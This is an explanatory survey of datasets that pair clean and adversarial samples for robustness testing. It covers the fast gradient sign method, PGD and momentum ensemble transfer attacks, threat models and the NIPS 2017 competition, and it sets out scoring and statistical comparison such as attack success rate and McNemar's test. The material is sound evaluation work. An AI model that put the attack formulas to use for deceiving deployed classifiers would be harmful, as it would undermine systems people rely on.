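# Datasets of paired clean and adversarial samples for testing the robustness of AI systems

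## What counts as a pair of clean and adversarial samples

An adversarial sample is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine learning model gives a wrong output, even though the correct output hasn't changed. The input before the alteration is the clean sample. Either can be a photograph, a recording, a sentence, a program or a prompt. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies producing such inputs as an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained model but not the model itself. It classifies tampering with the training data or the model's parameters separately, as a poisoning attack.

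*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) dates the first publication on the subject to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past simple filters by deliberately changing the text of e-mails. The name "adversarial examples" appeared about ten years later, after researchers found that deep neural networks fail on images with changes too small for a person to notice. Public datasets now pair clean samples with adversarial samples made from them, so that anyone can run both through a model and compare the outputs. The value of that comparison depends on how the two samples are related.

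### One photograph, changed by one brightness step

Probably the most familiar pair comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They started with a photograph of a panda from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved each of the numbers that encode the image up or down by 0.007, and GoogLeNet labelled the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A person cannot tell the two pictures apart, because 0.007 on GoogLeNet's internal scale is a single step of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. GoogLeNet labelled the added pattern alone "nematode", with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern was not simply a faint image of a gibbon.

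Small adversarial changes can have a large effect because the attacker chooses which numbers go up and which go down. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each of its n pixel values by a weight and adding up the products. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 150,000 pixel values, an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007 (invented but plausible figures), the total rises by 10.5, although no single value changes visibly. Random changes of the same size have an expected effect of zero, because the increases and decreases cancel on average.

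Deep networks are not linear in this way, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work. As evidence, they pointed to the success of an attack that relies on this assumption and needs little computation. At an ε of 0.25, it raised one network's error rate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to 89.4%.

### The attack as a maximisation

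Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task in what has become its usual form:

max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here x is the clean sample, written as a list of numbers, and y is its correct label. θ stands for the model's parameters, which the attacker cannot change. δ is the alteration, and S is the set of permitted alterations. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The attacker wants the alteration in S that makes the loss largest.

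For images, S usually contains every δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε, the perturbation budget. The altered values must also stay within the valid pixel range, a constraint that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) includes in its definition of the problem.

An attacker may also want one particular wrong answer. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model outputs anything other than y, from targeted attacks, which succeed only if it outputs a label chosen beforehand. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen label and minimizes the loss. Running such an attack takes little skill. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) shows an image of a golden retriever that SqueezeNet, a small network, classifies as a cabbage butterfly after the attack. The code was a demonstration script from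 a commercial toolbox, and the only significant edit was to replace "great white shark" with "cabbage butterfly".

Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a large network, so attacks use the gradient to increase the loss. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient. The fast gradient sign method, which produced the gibbon, takes a single step, using only the sign of each number in the gradient and moving every pixel value by ε in that direction. The method is crude, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that its inventors designed it to be fast, not to find the smallest change that fools the network.

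Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Π is the projection: wherever a step has carried a pixel value outside the budget, it puts the value back at the nearest permitted one. (The method has "descent" in its name, although the loss goes up, because it is descent on the negative of the loss.) A single step with α equal to ε, starting from the clean image, is the fast gradient sign method again.

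Projected gradient descent (PGD) might still stop at a local maximum where the loss is far below the highest possible. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that other attacks relying only on gradients would do little better, but granted that rare, much higher maxima could exist. An adversarial sample in a dataset is therefore whatever one attack found with one set of settings, and a stronger attack might have succeeded where that one found nothing.

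### Four conditions

Two files in a folder, one of which makes a model fail, are not yet much use for testing. A valid pair, as a working definition, meets four conditions:

- The dataset identifies the clean sample from which the adversarial sample came.
- The correct answer is the same for both.
- The makers state the threat model, meaning the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes.
- The makers record the surrogate model, meaning the model on which the attack computed the sample.

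The usual formal definition of an adversarial sample includes a clean sample. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines x′ as adversarial if the model misclassifies it and its distance from some natural input x is at most ε. Without x, users can't measure that distance or tell whether the model would have failed without the perturbation. Papers differ on whether the model must also classify x correctly, so it helps if a dataset includes the model's output for both inputs and lets users decide.

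In most image attacks, the correct answer is assumed to survive because a change within the budget is supposed to be too small to alter the true class. This is plainly safe for the panda. It is less obvious for the handwritten digits at an ε of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that each pixel there amounts to ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits without trouble. *Almost for Free* (2026), which makes adversarial images by passing photographs through specially optimised filters, reports that the changes are invisible at a weak setting and cause patches of visible blurring at a stronger one. Such blurring doesn't change what the image shows, but the larger the budget, the more the assumption needs checking by eye. In language, one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so the main difficulty is preserving the label.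 For malware, the size of the change hardly matters as long as the program still does its harm.

Carlini and colleagues observe that without a threat model, a claim that a model is robust tends to be either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker who can change an image without limit, for example, will always succeed. The attacker's goals matter as well as the limits. The maker of a virus scanner worries much more about malicious files that pass as harmless than about harmless files flagged as malicious.

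A threat model includes what the attacker knows about the target model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can use them to compute gradients. Black-box attackers lack the parameters, but some can query the model and see probabilities, some see only a label, and some have the training data. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds grey-box access, which falls between the two, and no-box access, where the attacker cannot even send queries. It also counts computing effort among the attacker's capabilities. Evaluators of defences mostly assume white-box access, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design leaks. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box attacker with the same limits, but not vice versa.

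What counts as a pair affects how far published numbers can be compared. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against directly comparing attack success rates across threat models or attack objectives.

White-box and black-box describe an attack's access to a particular target, so a ready-made sample can be white-box for the model it was computed against and black-box for another model that a user tests. A dataset therefore needs to record the surrogate, the model used to compute its samples. On the digits, the network with 89.4% error on samples computed against itself had only 40.9% error on samples computed against a second network, which Goodfellow and colleagues had trained to resist the attack. The direction of transfer can matter too. *Almost for Free* reports a filter's success relative to its success on the model used to optimise it, which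 is set at 100%. At the weaker setting, filters optimised on ResNet reached about half that on VGG and Inception, whereas filters optimised on VGG lost almost nothing on ResNet or Inception. If the surrogate isn't recorded, a low score could mean that the tested model is fragile, or only that the samples were computed against it.

### What a record should hold

The panda pair, written out as a database entry, would look like this.

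| Field | Entry for the panda pair |
|---|---|
| Clean input | The ImageNet photograph |
| Adversarial input | The same photograph, each value moved up or down by 0.007 |
| Correct label | Panda |
| Attack | Fast gradient sign method, untargeted |
| Settings | ε = 0.007 on GoogLeNet's input scale, one step |
| Surrogate model | GoogLeNet |
| Distance | 0.007, as the largest change to any value |
| Outcome on the surrogate | "Panda" at 57.7% before, "gibbon" at 99.3% after |

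The settings need to include the input scale. A change of 0.007 is about one brightness step on GoogLeNet's input scale but nearly two on the more common scale from 0 to 1, so a user who guessed the scale wrongly would get the perturbation budget wrong by almost a factor of two. For PGD, the settings also need to include the number of steps, the step size and the number of random restarts.

A stated distance should also name the measure used. Serban and colleagues explain the three in common use. L0 counts how many pixels changed, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images treated as lists of numbers, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. The panda image is extremely close to its adversarial version by L∞ but about as far from it as possible by L0, because nearly every pixel changed.

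Saving an adversarial sample as an 8-bit image file rounds every value to one of 256 levels, which can erase or distort a change as small as the one in the panda example. Dataset makers should therefore record the outcome they measure after saving and reloading the file.

### Hard cases

ImageNet-C resembles a large set of pairs. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog and compression, to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. Every damaged image has a known original and nearly always keeps its correct label, although fog can hide the object. The originals help separate a network's robustness from its accuracy on clean images. The error score on damaged images, averaged over the 15 kinds and measured relative to the older network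 AlexNet, fell from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for the newer ResNet-50. But when Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's errors on the clean images, the results suggested that robustness itself had declined slightly from AlexNet to ResNet.

ImageNet-C contains corrupted samples rather than adversarial ones. Its corruptions, such as snow, are the same whichever model is being tested, so there is no attacker, threat model or surrogate. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish their benchmark, which measures a classifier's average performance under corruptions chosen without regard to it, from adversarial robustness, which is performance under the worst small change tailored to the classifier.

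A system's average and worst-case performance can be very different. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Training on random noise also doesn't help much against computed changes. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit network on random noise of the same size as the attack, its error on adversarial samples stayed between 86% and 91%. Training on adversarial samples reduced the error to 17.9%.

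With ImageNet-A the trouble is the missing twin. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 ordinary, unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. They downloaded images from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, discarded every image that either of two ResNet-50 networks classified correctly or gave more than 15% confidence in the right class, and then picked clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 survived the networks, 1,452 survived a further cut for variety, and 80 made it into the set. A different network, DenseNet-121, scored about 2% on the result, where ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on normal images of the same classes. (These are scores from the period of the paper.)

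Hendrycks and colleagues recorded which models did the filtering, and people confirmed the labels. But nobody altered the photographs, so none has a clean version, and "unchanged answer" has no meaning here. The drop from 90% to 2% is between two collections of photographs that differ in setting, framing and much else. It shows that models share weaknesses, but pairs are needed to show what a particular change to an input does.

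Adversarial NLI has no clean originals, but it comes closer to being a paired dataset than that suggests. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave paid writers a passage and a target label and asked for a statement that fits the label but that a given model gets wrong. After each attempt, the writer saw the model's probabilities and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. One passage describes melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The writer wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model wrongly classified this as following from the passage.

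Adversarial NLI has a decent threat model, in which writers see the model's probabilities, get a limited number of tries, and can write anything that fits the label. The paper also names the models used in each round, which readers need to know to interpret the scores. BERT, the first round's own model, scores exactly 0% on that round's test set because the set contains only examples it got wrong, while RoBERTa, a stronger model trained on the same two standard datasets, scored 47.6%. The dataset lacks only a clean counterpart for each adversarial sample. The closest substitutes are a writer's failed attempts on the same passage, but these are separate sentences that the successful one need not resemble.

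Of the cases here, this set also gives the best evidence that the correct answer needs checking. Other people reviewed every statement that seemed to have fooled the model. Across the three rounds, the model's label differed from the writer's on 18.54% of all statements, but those where reviewers confirmed the writer's label made up only 9.52%. Reviewers therefore did not confirm close to half of the apparent successes, even though the writers were human and were trying to keep the label right.

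Some collections contain only clean samples, such as the images from the NIPS 2017 attack competition, which researchers use as a common starting point for attacks. These images become pairs only when someone runs an attack on them and publishes the adversarial samples with the attack settings and the surrogate model.

Attack software does not count as a dataset of pairs because it generates adversarial samples for each model instead of supplying a fixed set. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a package that takes a model, an input and an ε and computes a new adversarial sample for that model. The package contains methods but no samples. Two users with different models get different outputs from the same photograph, so neither has a fixed set unless they save the results. RobustBench, a leaderboard for defended image classifiers,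 does not count either, since it computes new attacks for each model.

### Why publish ready-made samples at all

A stored set of adversarial samples is often a weaker test of a defence than samples that software tailors to the model, but it has practical advantages, most obviously that it takes less computation and labour to use. A PGD attack with 100 steps and 10 restarts computes 1,000 gradients per image, or ten million for a test set of 10,000 images, and has to start over for every new model. Stored samples need only one forward pass each. Reusing samples saves even more effort when people write them. In Adversarial NLI, each verified success took the writers almost five minutes on average.

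Stored samples also give every team the same test. When each team runs its own attack, differences in step count or a careless setting can be mistaken for differences between models. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C a fixed dataset for this reason, to stop researchers from changing the criteria or picking the results that suit them, and the same reasoning applies equally to adversarial samples.

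Stored samples can also test models whose gradients the tester cannot get. A commercial service, for example, may return only a label. NIST lists this kind of query access among an attacker's capabilities, and stored samples need nothing more. They work because adversarial samples computed on one model often fool others, a property called transferability. Serban and colleagues note that the models fooled include ones that learn by quite different methods.

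Adversarial samples borrowed from another model are weaker than samples made for the model being tested. Mądry and colleagues attacked their own hardened network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Its accuracy fell to 46% under the strongest attack with full access to the network, but stayed above 64% under black-box and transferred attacks. A tester who runs somebody else's samples on a new model should expect accuracy closer to 64%.

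## How results on pairs are scored

A model tested on a pair gives one of four results. It is right on both samples, right only on the clean one, right only on the adversarial one, or wrong on both. The common scores are all counts of these results divided by something, and papers that share a name for a score don't always divide by the same thing. (Detectors need other scores, because their task is to tell the two halves of a pair apart.)

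Write f(x) for the model's answer to an input x. The i-th of N pairs has a clean sample xᵢ, an adversarial sample x′ᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ. The expression 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Then:

- clean accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ)
- robust accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1(f(x′ᵢ) = yᵢ)
- attack success rate (ASR) = Σ 1(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / Σ 1(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ)
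- accuracy drop = clean accuracy − robust accuracy

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020), Dong, Fu and colleagues define accuracy under attack and the success rate of untargeted attacks in this way. For targeted attacks, they divide the number of samples on which the model outputs the attacker's chosen label by all N, so the denominator can change within a single paper.

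### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs and a model gives these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Right on adversarial | Wrong on adversarial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on clean | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Wrong on clean | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

Clean accuracy is 900/1,000, or 90%. Accuracy on the adversarial samples is 380/1,000, or 38%, so the drop is 52 percentage points. The model is right on both samples in 360/1,000 pairs, or 36%. The attack success rate is 540/900, or 60%.

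Clean accuracy is how often the model is right when nobody attacks it, and robust accuracy is how often it is right when every input is altered in this way. The attack success rate is the share of the model's correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones, so it excludes inputs the model already got wrong. The accuracy drop reflects a net loss of 520 correct answers, since the model lost 540 and gained 20.

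Ready-made samples can produce unexpected gains like those 20 because an alteration computed to mislead one model may push a different model's output in any direction, including towards the correct answer.

Whether the 20 should count as robust depends on the definition. *RobustBlack* (2024) defines robust accuracy strictly, as the share of items on which the model is right for every permitted alteration. Making no change is normally a permitted alteration, so an item that the model gets wrong when clean can't qualify, and the figure falls from 38% to 36%. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also gets 36%, by attacking only the items that the model got right and counting the rest as errors. This figure equals the clean accuracy of 90% multiplied by the 40% of correct answers that survive the attack. Under the strict definition, 36% is an upper bound,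 since a stronger attack might make the model fail on some of the remaining 360.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate can rank two models in opposite orders. Dong and colleagues tested several defences on CIFAR-10 with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the model. At a budget of 8/255, RSE, a defence that injects random noise into the network and averages the predictions, kept 35.9% accuracy. Convex, a training method with provable guarantees, kept 32.9%. Their accuracy on clean images was 86.1% and 66.3%, so RSE lost about 58% of its accuracy and Convex about 50%. Someone choosing a model to deploy would probably prefer RSE because it is more accurate on both clean and attacked images, but there is a case for Convex when studying which training method resists the attack better. *RobustBlack* uses attack success rate to study resistance to attacks because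 it keeps differences in clean accuracy out of the comparison.

### Different numbers under one name

Most readers would expect "attack success rate" to mean the 60% in the example. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that combine sound, video and text, counts only answers that were correct before the attack, so that the model's ordinary errors don't inflate the rate. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) instead divides all wrong answers on adversarial samples by the number of pairs, which would give 62%. *RoMA* (2025), a study of tracing malware to the groups behind it, uses the term for the net loss of correct answers as a share of the correct answers on clean samples, which would be (900 − 380)/900, or 57.8%.

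The three figures are close only because the model in the example is accurate on clean samples. If a model gets half its clean samples wrong and an "attack" changes nothing, the success rate is 0% when the tester counts only answers that change from right to wrong, but 50% when the tester counts every wrong answer. The term has yet another meaning in the image dataset RAID, and the denominators in a 2026 malware dataset also need to be read carefully.

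*Shared Vulnerabilities* also defines a normalised rate for samples computed on another model, which is their success rate on the target divided by that of samples computed on the target itself. If samples from the other model succeed 20% of the time and those computed on the target succeed 40% of the time, the normalised rate is 0.5. This helps to show whether a low success rate on the target is because the samples transfer badly or because the target is hard to fool by any route.

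Without the clean version of each sample, a tester can only compute an estimate like *RoMA*'s, using the clean accuracy from a similar dataset. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared this estimate with the true attack success rate for all 684 combinations of 36 image classifiers and 19 attacks, using both versions of the images. The estimate was too low by 3.09 percentage points on average, because wrong answers that became right offset some of the right answers that became wrong. In the invented example, the gap is 2.2 points. The estimate still ranked the models consistently, so it is usable for a rough comparison, but a claimed difference of two or three points would be hard to trust.

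Two attack success rates can be computed with the same formula and still not be comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare the problem to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under a new treatment against three-year survival under the old one. The difference would not show which treatment is better, even if it were highly statistically significant. They say attack success rates should be compared only if the underlying quantities are worth comparing and the rates measure them validly. For a set of pairs, the first condition requires at least that the rates assume the same threat model, and the second requires that the labels treated as correct are correct.

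### Comparing two defences on the same samples

Suppose one defence protects the model in the example, and a tester runs a second defence on the same 1,000 adversarial samples. The second defence gets 400 right, and the first gets 380. Both are right on 340 samples and both are wrong on 560. Only the second is right on 60, and only the first is right on 40.

McNemar's test uses only the 100 samples on which the defences disagree. If neither defence were better, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and about 50 would go each way. With u and v for the two counts, the test statistic is

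χ² = (u − v)² / (u + v) = (60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so 4.0 is just past the usual threshold. The calculation excludes the 900 samples on which the defences agree. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which compares models on pairs of sentences, explains that items on which two measurements agree carry no information about a difference between them.

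Now treat 38% and 40% as results from two unrelated sets of 1,000 samples. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.38 × 0.62/1,000 + 0.40 × 0.60/1,000) ≈ 0.022

and the difference of 0.02 is only about 0.9 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. On the same scale, McNemar's test gives 2.0 standard errors.

Matching the items cut the standard error from 2.2 percentage points to 1.0. To get equally strong evidence from two separate test sets, the tester would need nearly 4,800 samples for each defence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the gain with the formula for the variance of a difference:

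Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term is large when the same items are hard for both models, as they usually are. In the example, it removes about four-fifths of the variance. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it needs no additional data.

McNemar's test needs the results for each item. From the totals of 380 and 400 alone, its statistic could be as high as 20, if the second defence were right wherever the first was, or as low as 0.5, if they were never right on the same sample. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses tests for unmatched data when only total scores are public. A dataset with stable identifiers allows the better, matched test only if the people who run models on it publish the models' answers for each sample.

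The verdict on these two defences depends on which version of McNemar's test the tester picks. A common variant subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which lowers the statistic to 3.61, below the threshold for significance. An exact calculation from coin-toss probabilities gives a p-value of 0.057, which is also not significant at the 0.05 level. A "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, gives 0.046, which is significant.

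Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, computed how these versions behave in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test gave a false alarm only 2.0% of the time on average, and the variant that subtracts 1 only 1.9%, so both miss real differences too often. The plain version's false alarm rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though it never exceeded 5.4%, and the mid-p version's rate never exceeded 5%. Fagerland and colleagues advise against using the exact test or the variant that subtracts 1 in any situation, yet *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence* uses that variant, and *evalci* uses the exact test below 25 disagreements and the same variant above. A tester should choose the version before looking at the results. For the two defences here, the data support little more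 than the conclusion that one is probably slightly better.

These calculations all assume the items are independent. A dataset with ten adversarial versions of each of 100 photographs has 1,000 pairs, but the ten versions of one photograph are likely to succeed or fail together. Miller found the same problem in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

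Language models also add noise, because they can answer the same prompt differently on each run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them. If the results are not matched by problem, two models' scores must differ by 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Matching them reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

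### Accuracy at different budgets

A score at one perturbation budget, ε, is one point on a curve that starts at clean accuracy, where ε is zero, and falls as ε grows. The tester can draw this curve without running a separate experiment for every ε by finding the smallest budget at which the attack fools the model on each image, using binary search if necessary. The accuracy at any ε is then the share of images that need a larger budget. A second kind of curve plots accuracy against the attacker's effort, measured in steps or queries. It can show that one defence lasted 100 steps and another only 10, even if both end at zero accuracy.

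Dong and colleagues drew both kinds of curve for 16 models, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, under 15 attacks. The models are old now, but the main finding is about method. Which defence looks better can depend on the attack setting. Two of the CIFAR-10 models were trained with different forms of adversarial training, PGD-AT and TRADES. PGD-AT was more accurate on clean images, with 87.3% against 84.9%. Under white-box attacks, TRADES was more accurate at a budget of 0.05 and PGD-AT at 0.15, so the curves cross at least twice. The second crossing matters less in practice, because 0.15 is almost five times the budget for which either model was trained.

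The choice of attack mattered much more than the budget. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 for every attack. BIM is an iterative attack very similar to PGD, and ADP is an ensemble whose training encourages its members to make diverse predictions.

| Model | Clean | One-step attack, white-box | BIM, white-box | BIM, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, no defence | 92.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% |
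| ADP | 94.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 71.4% |
| PGD-AT | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 70.2% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 72.2% |

ADP and PGD-AT have the same accuracy under the one-step attack, but PGD-AT keeps four times as much as ADP under BIM. The last column gives results on transferred samples, which were made using TRADES as the surrogate for the other three models and PGD-AT as the surrogate for TRADES. The undefended network does as well as PGD-AT on these samples, although the white-box attack fools it on every image. This is partly because the undefended network had higher clean accuracy to begin with, since it lost 24% of that accuracy and PGD-AT lost 20%. Even so, someone who had only the transferred samples would have seen almost no benefit from the defence.

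A fixed set with samples at one budget gives one point on each model's curve, and users cannot reconstruct the rest of the curve from it. Storing samples at several budgets gives several points, though they still come from one attack and one surrogate. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) criticises attack papers for using incompatible measures of success, such as the success rate at a fixed budget in one and the median size of the change in another. It summarises each curve by the area under it, and a smaller area indicates a more effective attack. The area is convenient for ranking attacks on one model, but it does not show where curves cross, as those of PGD-AT and TRADES do.

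### Which pairs the makers kept

Scores also depend on which pairs a dataset's makers leave out. Makers may publish only the attacks that worked because the failures seem useless. The two defences in the example scored 38% and 40% on the full set. If the makers keep only the 620 samples that the first defence gets wrong, it scores 0% and the second scores 60/620, or 9.7%. If they instead keep only the 600 that the second gets wrong, the second scores 0% and the first scores 40/600, or 6.7%. Which defence looks better therefore depends entirely on the filter. Adversarial NLI is filtered in this way by design.

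Dataset makers may also keep only the pairs whose clean sample a particular model answered correctly. This does little harm when scoring that model. In the example, it leaves 900 pairs, on which the model has 100% clean accuracy and 40% adversarial accuracy, so the attack success rate is 60%. But a second model will get some of the 900 clean samples wrong, so its clean accuracy will look worse than the first model's even if the two are equally good overall. Keeping only the clean samples that every model answered correctly removes this unfairness but leaves a set of easy items.

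Easy items can make a defence look far better than it is. Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, went looking for images that resist attack. They downloaded about a million photographs from Flickr, 1,000 for each ImageNet class, and kept the 434,337 that DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 all classified correctly. They then attacked each image with PGD on each network at an ε of 0.01. Only 15,554 images, under 4% of those attacked, kept their correct label on all three. (They named the collection ImageNet-R, but it is not the better-known dataset of that name, which contains drawings and other renditions.)

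Pestana and colleagues compared three groups of 5,000 of these images with three random groups of 5,000 from ImageNet. Under PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.01, ResNet-50 scored at most 0.1% on the random groups and 99.8% on the resistant ones. This difference proves little, because ResNet-50 was one of the networks used to choose the resistant images. VGG-16, which was not used to choose them, scored at most 0.7% on the random groups and 54.1% on the resistant ones, which is good evidence that some images are harder to attack on many networks. The advantage shrinks as the limit increases, and at 0.04 VGG-16 scored about 11% on the resistant images.

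The same paper tested BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of transformations to each image before classification. Under PGD at 0.01, VGG-16 with BaRT scored 55.4% on a resistant set and 1.1% on a non-resistant one. Without any defence, it scored 54.3% and 0%, so BaRT added about one point in each case. Reporting only the 55.4% figure would make BaRT seem like a useful defence.

Subtracting the undefended score does not always remove the bias. At a budget of 0.04, ResUpNet, a defence that tries to clean the image before classification, added 49 points on the resistant set and only 6 on the other set. According to Pestana and colleagues, some papers on defences have hand-picked clean images in this way and reported almost perfect results.

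## Image datasets and transfer between models

The makers of a fixed image set choose both the photographs and the surrogate model used to generate the adversarial samples. Few people who download the set will be testing that same model, so the samples are useful only if they transfer to other models. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the share that transfers ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the surrogate, the target and the data.

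### Why attacking several surrogates helps

Models that learn the same task from similar data rely on some of the same image features, so a change that raises one model's loss often raises another's. Each model also has its own quirks. An attack on a single surrogate model exploits both the shared features and that model's quirks, but exploiting the quirks helps little against a different target.

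Dataset makers can reduce the influence of the quirks by attacking M surrogates at once and maximising their average loss:

max over δ ∈ S of (1/M) Σ L(θₘ, x + δ, y)

Here θₘ stands for the parameters of the m-th surrogate. To see why this helps, suppose that each surrogate's gradient is the sum of a shared part s and an individual part uₘ. The gradient of the average loss is then

s + (1/M) Σ uₘ

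If the individual parts are unrelated and about equally large, averaging shrinks them by a factor of √M, or about 2.6 with seven surrogates, and leaves s unchanged. Real gradients don't split this neatly, but the calculation also suggests that an ensemble of seven near-copies of one network will help little, because their individual parts are nearly the same and averaging barely shrinks them.

### The NIPS 2017 competition images

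Google Brain organised a contest for the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference in which teams submitted programs rather than images. Each program was an untargeted attack, a targeted attack or a defended classifier. The organisers released 1,000 labelled photographs at the start for development and held back another 5,000 for the final round.

In the final round, the organisers split the 5,000 photographs into batches of 100 and gave each batch a random ε of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255. They ran every attack on every batch, with a limit of 500 seconds per batch, and projected the results back to within the batch's ε. Then they ran every defence on all the resulting images. The attacks couldn't query the defences or access their parameters, so they had to rely on transfer.

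Teams entered 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. An entry that crashed or ran out of time on any image did not count towards its opponents' scores. The published raw scores imply that 145 attacks and 105 defences remained, or more than 15,000 match-ups of 5,000 images each.

TsAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won both attack tracks. Its untargeted attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, against 34.6% for the fast gradient sign method. It used eight surrogates and averaged their logits (the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities) instead of their losses. It also added momentum to the usual iterative attack:

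gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

At each step, the attack scales the new gradient to a standard size, adds it to a running total g, and changes the image according to the signs in g. TsAIL took ten steps with a decay factor of μ = 1, so earlier gradients counted as much as the newest. The team reasoned that a single-step attack underfits the surrogate because the loss isn't linear over a large change, while an ordinary iterative attack overfits it and produces images that transfer poorly to other models. Momentum makes the direction steadier from one step to the next.

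Targeted attacks transferred much less well. The winning one, from TsAIL, had an average success rate of 40.2%. The team reported that its targeted samples did not transfer at all, so it attacked several commonly used networks. Every targeted attack failed every time against at least one defence.

The defence scores depend heavily on whether one looks at the average attack or the strongest.

| Defence | Accuracy, average over all attacks | Accuracy against its worst attack |
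|---|---|---|
| TsAIL (1st place) | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim (2nd) | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Rafael Moraes (24th) | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The average gives weak attacks the same weight as strong ones, and it includes the targeted attacks. A real attacker would pick whichever attack works best, so the last column is the better guide to security. By that measure, the 24th-placed defence was the best in the competition.

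Researchers now use the competition mainly for its 1,000 released photographs rather than its rankings. The photographs serve as clean samples for new attacks, including in papers from 2026. Their labels fit any ImageNet classifier, attacking all of them takes little compute, and earlier attack papers used them too. Attacks on the same photographs with different surrogates or budgets still produce different datasets.

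Accounts differ on where the photographs came from. Kurakin and colleagues describe them as new images that had never appeared in a public dataset, chosen so that entrants couldn't overfit to familiar pictures. Some later papers mistakenly give ImageNet as the source, probably because the organisers called the images "ImageNet-compatible", which means only that they fit ImageNet's classes. The source matters because classifiers do unusually well on photographs from their training data, which would raise the clean accuracy and make any drop look larger.

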